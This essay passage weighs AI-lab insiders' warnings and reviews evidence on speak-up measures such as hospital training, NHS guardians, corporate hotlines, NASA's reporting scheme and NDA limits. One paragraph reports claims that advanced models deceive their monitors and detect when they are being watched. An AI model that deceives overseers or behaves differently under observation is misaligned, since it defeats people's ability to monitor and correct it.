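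Insiders' fears also deserve less deference than their observations, because most of these people are forecasting what future models will do. They have seen unreleased models, which gives them a real advantage, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. An insider who predicts whether people could control one is extrapolating, much as an informed outsider would.

### Reasons to think it is not dark enough

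The people who know most about a particular failure may have the most to lose by describing it. Hundreds of employees can say they are frightened without revealing anything confidential, but a leak about a specific failed test is much easier to trace. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI may have had good grounds, and nothing connects the dismissals to Robinson's departure. But the dismissals gave remaining staff with sensitive knowledge a new reason not to share it.

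Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, official statements understate how worried the leaders are. Marks's remark about senior employees suggests the same. But both men were generalising from the colleagues they happened to know. An anonymous survey that recorded respondents' seniority could test the claim, but no lab has published one.

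Outsiders may hear too much from frightened staff about the distant future and too little from well-informed staff about recent events. These errors don't cancel out, because outsiders could overestimate how afraid the average employee is and still underestimate the number of hidden incidents.

### What a broader survey shows

A survey can avoid part of the problem by inviting researchers whether or not they have a complaint. Nolan cites the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%.

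Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is therefore not wildly different from opinion in the wider field. It is still more pessimistic, because his estimate covers a single decade and the survey set no deadline. The survey is also four years old, a long time in AI, and it covered researchers in general rather than the staff of a few labs.

The survey's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, yet it received twice the probability. When a change of wording can double an estimate, outsiders should not read much into the difference between one researcher's 5% and another's 10%. Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure respondents' fear without revealing how many failed tests they knew about.

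### Weighing a letter, a quotation and a fact

A resignation letter is good evidence of what its author believes, especially when the author gave up a well-paid job over those beliefs. But readers already know that many insiders are afraid, so each new letter expressing the same fear should change their estimate of the risk less than the last. A letter's value depends more on what its author could observe than on how alarmed it sounds. Robinson is especially worth reading on how OpenAI prepares its safety reports, and Coxon on how staff attitudes differ between two labs.

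Readers of an anonymous quotation depend on the reporter to have checked that the source is real and well placed, but they can still look for support elsewhere. Mills's sources said that advanced models deceive the people who monitor them, and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, had said under his own name in September that models can tell when someone is watching, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). In the replies that Mills quotes, the two companies do not deny that they have models they can't yet safely release. It is therefore reasonable to believe that such models exist and that some staff are alarmed by them, though it is unclear how many staff are.

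A checkable fact from a named person should usually carry the most weight, because the company can produce records to refute it and the speaker's reputation suffers if it is false. A company's denial alone should not settle the matter, as Microsoft's first answer about the GPT-4 test showed. But one fact can't establish a pattern. If OpenAI did take two and a half hours to stop a run after an alert, outsiders would also need to know how many other alerts there were that month and how quickly the company responded to them.

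## Do speak-up measures inside organisations work?

Employers who want to hear more from their staff can train people to speak up, appoint someone to receive concerns, or set up a confidential reporting system. Most research on these measures comes from hospitals, and some from aviation and large American companies. Researchers have judged success by very different outcomes, which the table ranks starting with the one furthest from preventing harm.

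| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to speak | Surveys that ask staff whether they would raise a concern | People may not do what they say they would |
| Observed speaking | Watching staff in a staged or real situation | People may speak more when they know someone is watching |
| Reports filed | Counting reports | The count also depends on how many problems there are |
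| Management action | Checking whether managers investigated or fixed the problem | A quick reply can look like a solution |
| Harm prevented | Counting injuries, accidents, lawsuits or fines | Many other things affect these numbers |

A measure that gets staff to speak up won't necessarily get managers to act. Training might have led the Chester consultants to raise their suspicions some months earlier, but it would not have made the hospital's managers call the police.

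Researchers also need a comparison group to show that a measure caused a change, because staff might have become more outspoken anyway, for example under a new manager. In the most convincing studies, researchers choose at random who gets the measure.

### Training

Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies published by the end of 2012. Five dealt with training. In two, junior doctors spoke up more afterwards, and in the other three, more participants felt able to speak up.

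Few of the 26 studies looked directly at whether speaking up made patients safer. In one, about three-quarters of doctors remembered a case in which a junior doctor had spoken up to prevent harm. Speaking up plausibly helped in those cases, but nobody can check what would have happened if the junior doctor had kept quiet. Another study, with few participants, suggested that staff may take less care if they rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes.

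O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, screened more than 3,000 records and found only 14 attempts to improve speaking up or psychological safety in health care. The results were mixed, which they attributed to a lack of objective measures. They also doubted that education alone could change deeply rooted habits.

Two studies gave anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up and put them in simulated cases where they had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that the workshop improved speaking up, but they had told participants to expect chances to practise, and the scores were still lower than they had hoped. Raemer and colleagues tested a similar workshop in a randomised experiment and found no statistically significant effect. Only a quarter of their participants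 spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. Their result is more convincing because they assigned participants at random, although a trial can miss a small benefit.

Thomas and colleagues had more success with training that covered a range of team behaviours. In a simulated resuscitation afterwards, trained participants asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than a control group. This is fairly good evidence that training can change what people do in a simulation, but it may not carry over to real work, where a colleague might hold a grudge against someone who speaks up.

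Other researchers have used videos of senior staff to encourage speaking up. Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported it. The nurses then discussed what held them back and drew up action plans. Their scores on a survey about speaking up improved significantly, while those of a control group did not. O'Connor and colleagues showed new doctors videos of senior doctors describing how they had struggled to assert themselves as interns. The effects on attitudes were mixed, and the new doctors' behaviour did not improve significantly in exercises with actors playing patients. A hospital that only surveyed its staff could easily have missed this.

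Some hospitals have combined training with team routines. Ginsburg and Bain studied an emergency department that introduced role-playing, short team meetings, debriefings and one-to-one meetings, under a new hospital policy that held staff responsible for speaking up about unsafe conduct. The department had scored about the same for teamwork as the intensive care unit, which served as the control group, but scored significantly higher afterwards. The score combined several aspects of teamwork, and Ginsburg and Bain did not report speaking up separately. Because they compared only two departments, any other change in the emergency department could also explain the result.

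Only one of the 14 attempts came close to measuring harm. Johnson and Kimsey ran a course after which 78% of participants felt better able to question people in authority. The number of near misses and serious events that needed a full investigation also fell markedly. The course may have made care safer, but staff may also have reported a smaller share of near misses. Edmondson met the same problem when she tried to compare hospital units by their recorded errors. Shapiro and colleagues reported that concerns about unprofessional behaviour increased over the three years after their training. A fall in one count and a rise in another can both look like success, so researchers should say in advance which change they expect and why.

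A third review, *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022), covered 34 papers from several countries and found the same weaknesses, with researchers often repeating the design flaws of earlier studies. Jones, Maben and colleagues also argued that hierarchy and working relationships often override even well-designed training. On the evidence so far, training can probably get people to speak up more in a rehearsed situation. It is uncertain whether they do so at work months later, and there is almost no evidence that patients benefit.

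### A route past the person who won't listen

Some concerns go unheeded because staff do not know whom to tell next. At a 691-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States, a cardiologist prescribed a heart drug to a patient whose heart tracing showed that it would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists objected strongly, but the cardiologist insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. The hospital reviewed the case and concluded that the nurses had no clear way to take their objection further. It then drew up an ordered list of people staff could contact immediately if a doctor would not listen.

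Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, surveyed the nursing staff a year or more after the hospital introduced the list. Of the 128 people whose answers they analysed, 89 had at some point worried that a doctor or other provider could harm a patient. More than half of those 89 had hesitated to speak up because they did not know whom to contact beyond that person and their own supervisor. Long-serving staff had also hesitated for this reason.

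Most respondents liked the new pathway. About a quarter had already used it, and 79% said they would use it if they were worried about a patient. But only 46% agreed that it had made them more confident about reporting concerns, and 47% were unsure how to use it. The hospital had posted copies at every nursing station without the phone numbers, which only supervisors and managers had.

Sur and colleagues call the pathway simple and effective, but their survey can't show that it is effective. They had no earlier survey and no comparison hospital, and they did not record how often staff used the pathway or what happened when they did. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,400 eligible staff responded, and those people may have been unusually interested in safety. The survey measured willingness to speak up, but the hospital had created the pathway because staff had spoken up and a doctor had overruled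 them. To find out whether the pathway works, the hospital would need to record each use and whether anyone stopped the treatment.

### England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians

England has tried a much larger measure, appointing people in the NHS to receive staff concerns. After his inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, Robert Francis reviewed how the NHS treated staff who spoke up. His 2015 report found that many staff were reluctant to speak up because they thought it would be futile, and that some had suffered for doing so. One of its 20 principles led to the Freedom to Speak Up guardian, a person any worker can approach outside the normal chain of management. NHS trusts had to appoint guardians from October 2016, and a new National Guardian's Office trained and supported them.

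Guardians can take a concern to senior managers or the board, and they are supposed to make sure somebody responds. Official guidance tells them to work within a trust's existing procedures, as an additional route for concerns that staff have already raised without result. The trust they must challenge also employs them and funds the role from its own budget.

Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians by telephone. They also spent three months at each of six trusts, where they interviewed staff and observed about 240 hours of meetings and other work. The role varied so much that they called the title an umbrella term for several different jobs. Some guardians worked full-time with a budget, while others fitted the work around another job. Most trusts had invested very little.

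Many guardians said they lacked the time to respond properly to each concern, let alone look for patterns across them, and many found the work stressful. A summary by NIHR, which funded the study, quotes one guardian who was so senior that some staff hesitated to approach them. But the same guardian thought junior guardians struggled to get answers from managers.

The role worked best in what the researchers called "curious" trusts, whose leaders looked for problems and compared guardians' data with other information. But a curious trust might have handled concerns well without a guardian. The study is good evidence of how the role worked in practice and what hindered it, but it can't show whether guardians got staff to speak up more or made patients safer. Jones and colleagues considered it pointless to compare guardians' performance across such different trusts. If the government had introduced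 guardians in some trusts a year or two before the others, researchers could have compared the two groups to estimate the role's effect.

#### What a fivefold rise in cases means

*Every Voice Counts* (May 2026), the final report of the National Guardian's Office, records that staff brought 7,087 cases to guardians in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. But in the first half of 2025/26 they brought 18,113, almost the same number as a year earlier.

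The rise could mean that staff had come to trust guardians. Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback in the first half of 2025/26, 74% said they would speak up again. But feedback came from fewer than a third of cases, and people who had a bad experience may not have wanted to respond.

The rise could also mean that the NHS had more problems, or that staff had lost confidence in their own managers and turned to a guardian instead. A case can fall under several headings. About 42% of recent cases involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour, 39% worker safety or wellbeing, 18% bullying or harassment, and only 17% patient safety or the quality of care. One guardian told the researchers, "I do get patient safety concerns but not as much as I should."

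A third explanation is that there were more guardians. NHS trusts had about 200 in 2017. By March 2026 there were 1,519 across 820 organisations, including hospices, general practices and private providers. Without a breakdown of cases by type of organisation, outsiders can't tell whether demand on each guardian rose or fell. The average was about 35 cases per guardian in 2017/18 and 25 more recently, but only 417 of the current guardians work in NHS trusts. If trusts accounted for nearly all the cases, each trust guardian would have had about 90 a year.

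Guardians also count cases in different ways. Jones and colleagues found serious problems with the accuracy and consistency of the data, and wondered whether anyone could ever interpret a rise or fall in cases. As with AI labs, nobody knows what share of concerns is reported.

The NHS staff survey offers a separate check because it also covers people who have never contacted a guardian. In the 2025 survey, the score for speaking up fell from 6.45 to 6.37 out of 10, its lowest in five years. The questions behind it separate feeling safe from expecting action:

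| Concern | Felt safe raising it | Trusted the organisation to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Anything else that worried them | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The survey makes it harder to argue that the rise in cases reflects growing trust across the NHS. Guardians may still have helped the staff who brought the 38,000 cases, a small minority of a workforce of well over a million, while most of their colleagues became more sceptical. The survey also can't show that guardians failed, because confidence might have fallen further without them.

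The National Guardian's Office called the difference between feeling safe to speak up and expecting action an "action gap", and warned that staff who are encouraged to speak and then ignored may become disillusioned. This fits the research on futility. A guardian can make it safer to raise a concern, but usually can't hire more midwives or overrule a medical director.

Some staff still suffered for speaking up. Guardians recorded signs of this in 475 cases in the first half of 2025/26, or 2.6% of cases. That figure probably excludes people who suffered later and never told the guardian. In a separate review, about 60% of temporary workers felt they had no voice in the NHS, and many feared losing future shifts.

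#### The office closes

The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient safety had recommended that hospitals and other providers take over the office's responsibilities, and that NHS England, which oversees the health service, run the related national work. The guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires organisations to have one.

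NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements, under which NHS England provides the basic training and answers guardians' questions, while each organisation is responsible for its guardian's further training and support. The office's separate reviews of how organisations handle speaking up have ended. Many of the people NHS England consulted valued the idea of those reviews but felt they had not had the intended effect. Some also worried that guardians would hesitate to ask a regulator for help.

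NHS England now collects data only from trusts and the boards that plan local services, and has paused collection from general practices and private providers while it reviews the system. This will make the figures even harder to interpret, because part of any fall in the national total in 2026/27 will come from counting fewer organisations.

### Company hotlines

Since 2002, American law has required public companies to give staff a confidential way to report accounting concerns. Many companies buy a hotline service from an outside firm and use it for all kinds of complaints. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems.

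Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting only 0.7%. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

The two researchers summarise an earlier version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically vary. The companies with higher use had 3.9% fewer lawsuits pending the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

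Stubben and Welch think hotlines let managers deal with problems before anyone sues. This explanation is reasonable. Companies with serious problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits, and this possible source of error would hide a benefit from hotlines. Yet the researchers found fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports.

However, good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch found that companies with active hotlines were more profitable, and that those with weaker governance used their hotlines less. They adjusted for differences they could measure, but executives' honesty is hard to measure. They also didn't randomly assign which companies had hotlines or encouraged their use. The study therefore gives good evidence that heavier hotline use is associated with fewer legal problems, but only moderate evidence that it reduces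 them.

Lawsuits and fines measure harm more directly than survey answers do, but they reflect only harm that somebody discovered and pursued. A company that quietly settles a complaint after a hotline report may avoid a lawsuit that would have made documents public. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier hotline use was associated with more reports to regulators. A hotline at an AI lab could likewise help managers fix a dangerous fault without telling outsiders about it.

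Some hotlines also fail before anyone can assess a report. In the study later published as *Paper Versus Practice*, Eugene Soltes tested hotlines at nearly 250 companies by sending them four different inquiries about alleged misconduct. At one in five companies, he met an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line, a broken email address or directions to the wrong website. About 10% of companies did not respond in good time.

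Most companies responded promptly to the test inquiries, and Soltes's working paper *The Difficulty of Being Good* concluded that people exaggerate how often companies disregard allegations. The test is direct evidence of whether a message gets through and receives an answer. However, a company can reply without investigating, and managers may deal quickly with a stranger's inquiry but slowly with a complaint about a star employee.

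Hotlines may be worst at the companies that most need them. Soltes found that companies likely to have weak internal controls, and those that regulators had recently punished, were more likely to discourage anonymous reports. In the earlier version of their study, Stubben and Welch found less hotline use at companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation.

### Aviation's confidential reports

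American aviation has run a confidential reporting scheme for 50 years. It began after a warning came too late to prevent a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Similar wording had confused United Airlines crews weeks before.

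It is unclear who knew about the earlier confusion. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* states that United shared its incident only within the company. But Linda Connell, who directed the reporting scheme until 2018, gave a different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article for the American pilots' association AOPA. She said United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, and that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. If she is right, United did not keep the incident secret, and the FAA did not act on the warning.

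The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but Connell said it had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union argued that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, and proposed that NASA receive the reports instead. NASA took over in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to an early account by Billings.

NASA's procedure protects people who report in several steps:

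1. Two analysts, usually with long experience in aviation, read each report within five working days.
2. If they need more detail, they can telephone the person who sent it.
3. They remove everything that could identify that person and send back the part of the form with the name on it, as proof of the report.
4. They destroy the original and add selected reports to a public database.

The FAA also promises not to fine people or suspend their licences for a violation they report, provided they broke the rule by accident and sent the report within ten days. The promise does not cover crimes, accidents or people the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. People also have other reasons to report. Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules. She also said the scheme had never revealed the identity of anyone who reported.

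The jump from no reports to more than a thousand is unusually strong evidence that a scheme's design affects how many people use it, because the pilots and airlines were largely the same and only months separated the two schemes. But the new scheme combined an independent recipient with a strong promise of immunity, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

There is also some evidence that the reports lead to action. During those first three months, NASA sent 130 alerts about possible hazards to the FAA and others. It received 108 responses, and in 70 cases the recipient was acting on the problem. By the end of 2023, the scheme had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In recent examples given by NASA, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint a confusing marking and the FAA promised to correct a chart. NASA has no power to order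 such changes.

These fixes probably prevented some accidents, but nobody has measured how many. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also gained better aircraft, training and warning systems in that time. No comparable country had all of those improvements without confidential reporting, so researchers can't isolate the scheme's effect.

Safety reports can achieve little when nobody studies them together. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA already had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. It also found that local air traffic controllers had raised concerns and made recommendations, and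 that the FAA had not acted on them.

Investigators heard that several reporting systems had recorded thousands of these encounters, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. The FAA had mostly examined them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged them from filing reports because reports "made the facility look bad".

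## Do limits on gag clauses, legal protection and rewards bring out more?

Hospital guardians, company hotlines and NASA's reporting scheme mostly carry warnings to managers or officials. Governments can also encourage people to speak up through laws that limit what employers can make staff sign, forbid retaliation, or pay people who report wrongdoing. The contract limits are especially useful to study because researchers have measured both what the public learned afterwards and what regulators received.

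### Employer reviews after three states limited NDAs

After the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment took off in late 2017, several American states restricted the agreements that had kept victims quiet. Most of the first laws dealt almost entirely with sexual harassment, but between January 2019 and January 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide a wider range of unlawful conduct. Companies could still protect trade secrets.

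Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what happened next on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate their employers from one to five stars and list the pros and cons of working there. The reviews are anonymous, but employers have filed more than 100 lawsuits to identify the reviewers, so an NDA could still make a reviewer hesitate.

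Comparing California's reviews before and after its law would mix the law's effect with those of other changes there, such as a higher minimum wage. The researchers therefore combined three comparisons, using a method set out in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier draft with slightly smaller estimates. They compared ratings in industries where many workers have NDAs, such as finance (70%), with ratings in industries where fewer do, such as construction (41%). They measured how this gap changed when a state's law took effect, then subtracted the change in the same gap in other states.

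Suppose ratings in California fall by 0.30 stars in finance and 0.10 in construction, a difference of 0.20. In other states they fall by 0.10 and 0.05, a difference of 0.05. The estimated effect of the law is then a drop of 0.15 stars (0.20 minus 0.05). The subtraction removes the effect of anything that lowered all Californian ratings equally or lowered finance ratings equally across the country.

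The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star from an average of about 3.5, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the cons of their job and no more on the pros. They also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which makes a review more believable.

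Few reviews mention harassment, so the rise in mentions is small in absolute terms. In the draft, the share of reviews that mention it rose from about 1.9% to 2.3%.

Sockin and colleagues think it unlikely that ratings fell because workplaces had become worse, since an employer who can no longer hide misconduct has more reason to prevent it. The fall in hidden job titles also fits their explanation better, because a worse job doesn't by itself make a critic less afraid of being identified.

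### Why it matters that ratings spread apart

The fall in ratings was concentrated among employers whose ratings were already low, and the ratings of different employers in the same labour market spread further apart. This gave job seekers a better idea of which employers to avoid, whereas an equal fall for every employer would have shown only that working life was worse than they had thought. NDAs seem to have hidden more about the worse employers and so made them look more like the better ones.

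The Glassdoor results suggest that gag clauses could also mislead outsiders who compare AI labs, and that limiting the clauses could partly correct the error.

However, the evidence on the spread of ratings is weaker than the evidence on their average. The draft estimated that the standard deviation across employers rose by 3%, and that the gap between an employer a quarter of the way up the rankings and one three-quarters of the way up grew by 13%. The researchers called these results somewhat noisy because the spread had also varied before the laws took effect.

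### What the business press reported

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, tested whether the same three laws affected press coverage of 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. They compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies based elsewhere. After the laws, coverage rose by about 0.24 articles per company per quarter, or 6% of the average of 3.9.

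The increase came from non-financial news, especially articles on legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime. The share of non-financial articles with a negative tone rose by about one percentage point, while the positive share did not change significantly. Stock prices also reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that investors learned something new from them.

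Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news or in the companies' own press releases. This is a useful check because the laws did not free anyone to discuss earnings. If reporters had become more interested in Californian companies, financial coverage should have grown too. But the check can't rule out that reporters became more interested in misconduct at those companies for some other reason.

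The researchers also searched the text of the articles for signs that an employee had talked. The number of articles citing employees or anonymous sources rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one extra article per company every 17 years. The increase is statistically significant but makes up only about 6% of the total rise in coverage. The count is an imperfect measure of employees who spoke, because some reporters may have relied on staff without citing them, and "people familiar with the matter" may be lawyers or suppliers.

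Coverage grew mainly at companies with large workforces and those already getting a lot of press attention. Holstead and colleagues suggest that large companies have more trouble working out who leaked.

### Safety inspections and injuries

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects some sites because a worker has complained. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, compares sites in states that limited non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with sites elsewhere. Inspections prompted by whistleblowers increased significantly in the states with limits, and so did reported violations. The effect was stronger in industries that use NDAs heavily, as one would expect if the agreements had been keeping people quiet.

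Injuries then fell at the sites that OSHA inspected after a tip. This evidence goes further than reviews and news articles because it links new information to official action and less harm. But injuries rose at the same companies' sites in states without such laws. The finding doesn't show why, but the companies may have moved dangerous work into those states or safety staff out of them. If some of the harm only moved, the laws did less good overall than the drop at the inspected sites suggests.

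Sockin and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their draft and estimated that OSHA inspections after complaints rose by 43%. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and the pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain. In *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a wider set of state laws and also found that workplace safety improved. Employers in those states filled vacancies faster, so greater openness doesn't seem to have put job seekers off in general.

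### How much could something else explain?

Most of this evidence depends on three states, so one unusual event in California could skew the results of several studies at once. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they had studied unrelated laws. Sockin and colleagues tested how easily chance could produce their result. They repeated the analysis 500 times, each time pretending that three randomly chosen states had passed the laws. Ratings fell by more than in the real data in 5% of these trials, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

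They also examined each state separately and found that ratings fell clearly in California and Illinois but not in New Jersey. New Jersey's law was the narrowest, covering only discrimination, retaliation and harassment, so if the laws caused the declines, a weak effect there would be expected. However, Holstead and colleagues found a significant rise in news coverage in all three states.

The #MeToo movement is a more serious rival explanation, because it both led to the laws and encouraged people to speak. In October 2017 The New York Times revealed that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had harassed employees for decades. Sockin and colleagues found that ratings in the three states dipped over the next three months in industries with many NDAs. That dip faded before the laws took effect, so the later fall is unlikely to be a simple continuation of it.

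Publicity still seems to account for some of the changes in ratings and hidden job titles, perhaps 20 to 30%. News about NDAs peaked in the three states in the year before their laws took effect. A worker can't rely on a law she has never heard of, so publicity may be part of how such laws work. The three laws also forbade retaliation against people who used their new freedom. These studies therefore can't show what limits on contracts would achieve without the publicity or the added protection.

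The pandemic began about two months after the Illinois law took effect. Holstead and colleagues compared each industry with the same industry in other states, which removes the pandemic's nationwide effects on that industry but not effects specific to one industry in one state. The California and New Jersey laws are less exposed to this problem because they took effect in early 2019. The researchers found more coverage in the first two quarters after each law took effect, which in those two states was well before the pandemic.

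#### Laws that cover only unlawful conduct

All three laws protect people who reveal unlawful behaviour, but not those who reveal dangers that are legal. Yet Glassdoor reviewers also gave lower marks for matters that rarely involve a crime, such as career opportunities and senior management. Workers may have felt freer to speak than the law made them, perhaps because employers rewrote their contracts or stopped sending threatening letters. Alternatively, something other than the law may have made reviewers more negative, which would weaken the whole result.

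California's restrictions on gag clauses left some criticism of AI labs unprotected. By 2022 the state had extended them to severance agreements, but in 2024 departing OpenAI staff still had to sign a ban on criticizing the company or risk losing their equity. The restrictions protected information about unlawful acts, so they would not have freed a former employee to call a lawful release reckless.

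### What the limits cost

When the law frees workers to speak out, employers may respond in ways lawmakers did not intend. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 50,000 venture-backed American startups from 2014 to 2022, a period in which 14 states limited NDAs that cover up harassment or discrimination. Startups based in those states then hired about 8% fewer women than startups elsewhere. The fall was concentrated among junior women and largest in small or male-dominated companies.

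Chen and colleagues think that founders feared public accusations and avoided hiring people who might make them. Some of their checks support this. The same startups did not hire fewer women outside their home state, and Google searches for #MeToo did not predict hiring. But the startups also promoted more women to management, and more of their male managers left, so the laws' total effect on women is less clear than the hiring figure suggests. An AI lab that could no longer silence its critics might hire fewer people who seem likely to criticise it, or tell fewer such people about its tests.

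Critics of these laws have also predicted that companies will refuse to settle if they can't buy silence. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) summarises a test of that prediction in Los Angeles County. California's STAND Act bans settlements that hide the facts of a filed harassment or discrimination claim, but lets the parties keep the amount and the victim's identity secret. Researchers analysed more than 250,000 cases from before and after the ban. Filings dropped modestly, and slightly more cases lasted longer than 18 months. Of nearly two dozen lawyers interviewed, only one thought victims had lost bargaining power, and only in about a tenth of cases.

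These figures show that the ban disrupted the courts very little, but they do not measure how many victims used their freedom to speak or what the public learned from them.

Small differences in wording can leave a law with almost no force. Stanford Law School calls the rules in five states, including New York and Illinois, "phantom reforms" because they allow a secret settlement if the person complaining prefers it. A company can refuse to pay unless the person states that preference. Illinois's rule on settlements is therefore much weaker than the state's rule on employment contracts, which the Glassdoor study examined.

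### Who reveals fraud, and do rewards help?

Contracts are only one of the things that deter insiders from speaking. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the process, which was not always the person who became famous for it. For example, they credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower.

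Employees revealed 17% of the frauds. The media and industry regulators each revealed 13%, and auditors revealed 10%. The SEC, the financial markets regulator, revealed only 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because an employee who secretly tipped off a journalist would probably count as "media".

Some of these employees could expect a reward under the US False Claims Act, which lets a person who exposes fraud against the federal government receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their staff are more likely to qualify. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other industry characteristics. The employees who won cases under the Act received $46.7 million on average.

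This suggests that money brings people forward, but the sample is small. The percentages imply that only about one fraud in nine was in health care, so the 41% is probably about ten employees or fewer. Health care workers may also feel a stronger duty to speak because patients could be hurt, and more of them may see the false bills.

The SEC's own programme pays 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from a tip. It recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. We can't tell from that total how much fraud the SEC would have found without paying. Experiments can isolate the effect of a reward, and Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier which found that rewards make participants more likely to report wrongdoing. But participants don't risk their careers, so the size of the effect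 may be different in real workplaces.

Both American programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the money that the government collects. A company that has broken no law pays no penalty, so an engineer who warned of a dangerous but lawful model would earn no reward. The tip would also go to officials, who may never publish it.

### Does banning retaliation bring out more?

In 2002, after Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave legal protection to employees of listed companies who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the law affected whether employees exposed fraud, but the share of frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24% after new standards gave them more responsibility for finding it. The study covers frauds only up to 2004, so employees had little time to learn about their new rights or see whether courts would enforce them.

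Among employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities. Many said they would not come forward again. In 45% of the cases that employees revealed, the employee did not give their name.

There is better evidence that protection makes workplaces safer. Many states have adopted an exception to at-will employment that forbids employers to fire people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that adopting the exception substantially reduced workplace injuries. Workers protected from firing might also report more of their injuries, in which case the true fall was larger. But the exception also covers injury claims, so employers may have improved safety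 because injuries became more expensive, rather than because anybody revealed a hidden danger.

Protection also seems to work better when people hear that regulators act on complaints. For some years, OSHA used a cutoff to decide which safety violations to announce in a press release. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be similar apart from the publicity. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses the cutoff to measure the effect of that publicity. After a press release, tips from workers at nearby sites in the same industry rose by about 15%.

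The rise was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, when newspapers covered the release, and in counties with stronger protection for employees. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. A regulator can copy this easily, since the workers who came forward had the same contracts and legal rights as before. But it can announce violations only if it has rules to enforce and inspectors who find breaches.

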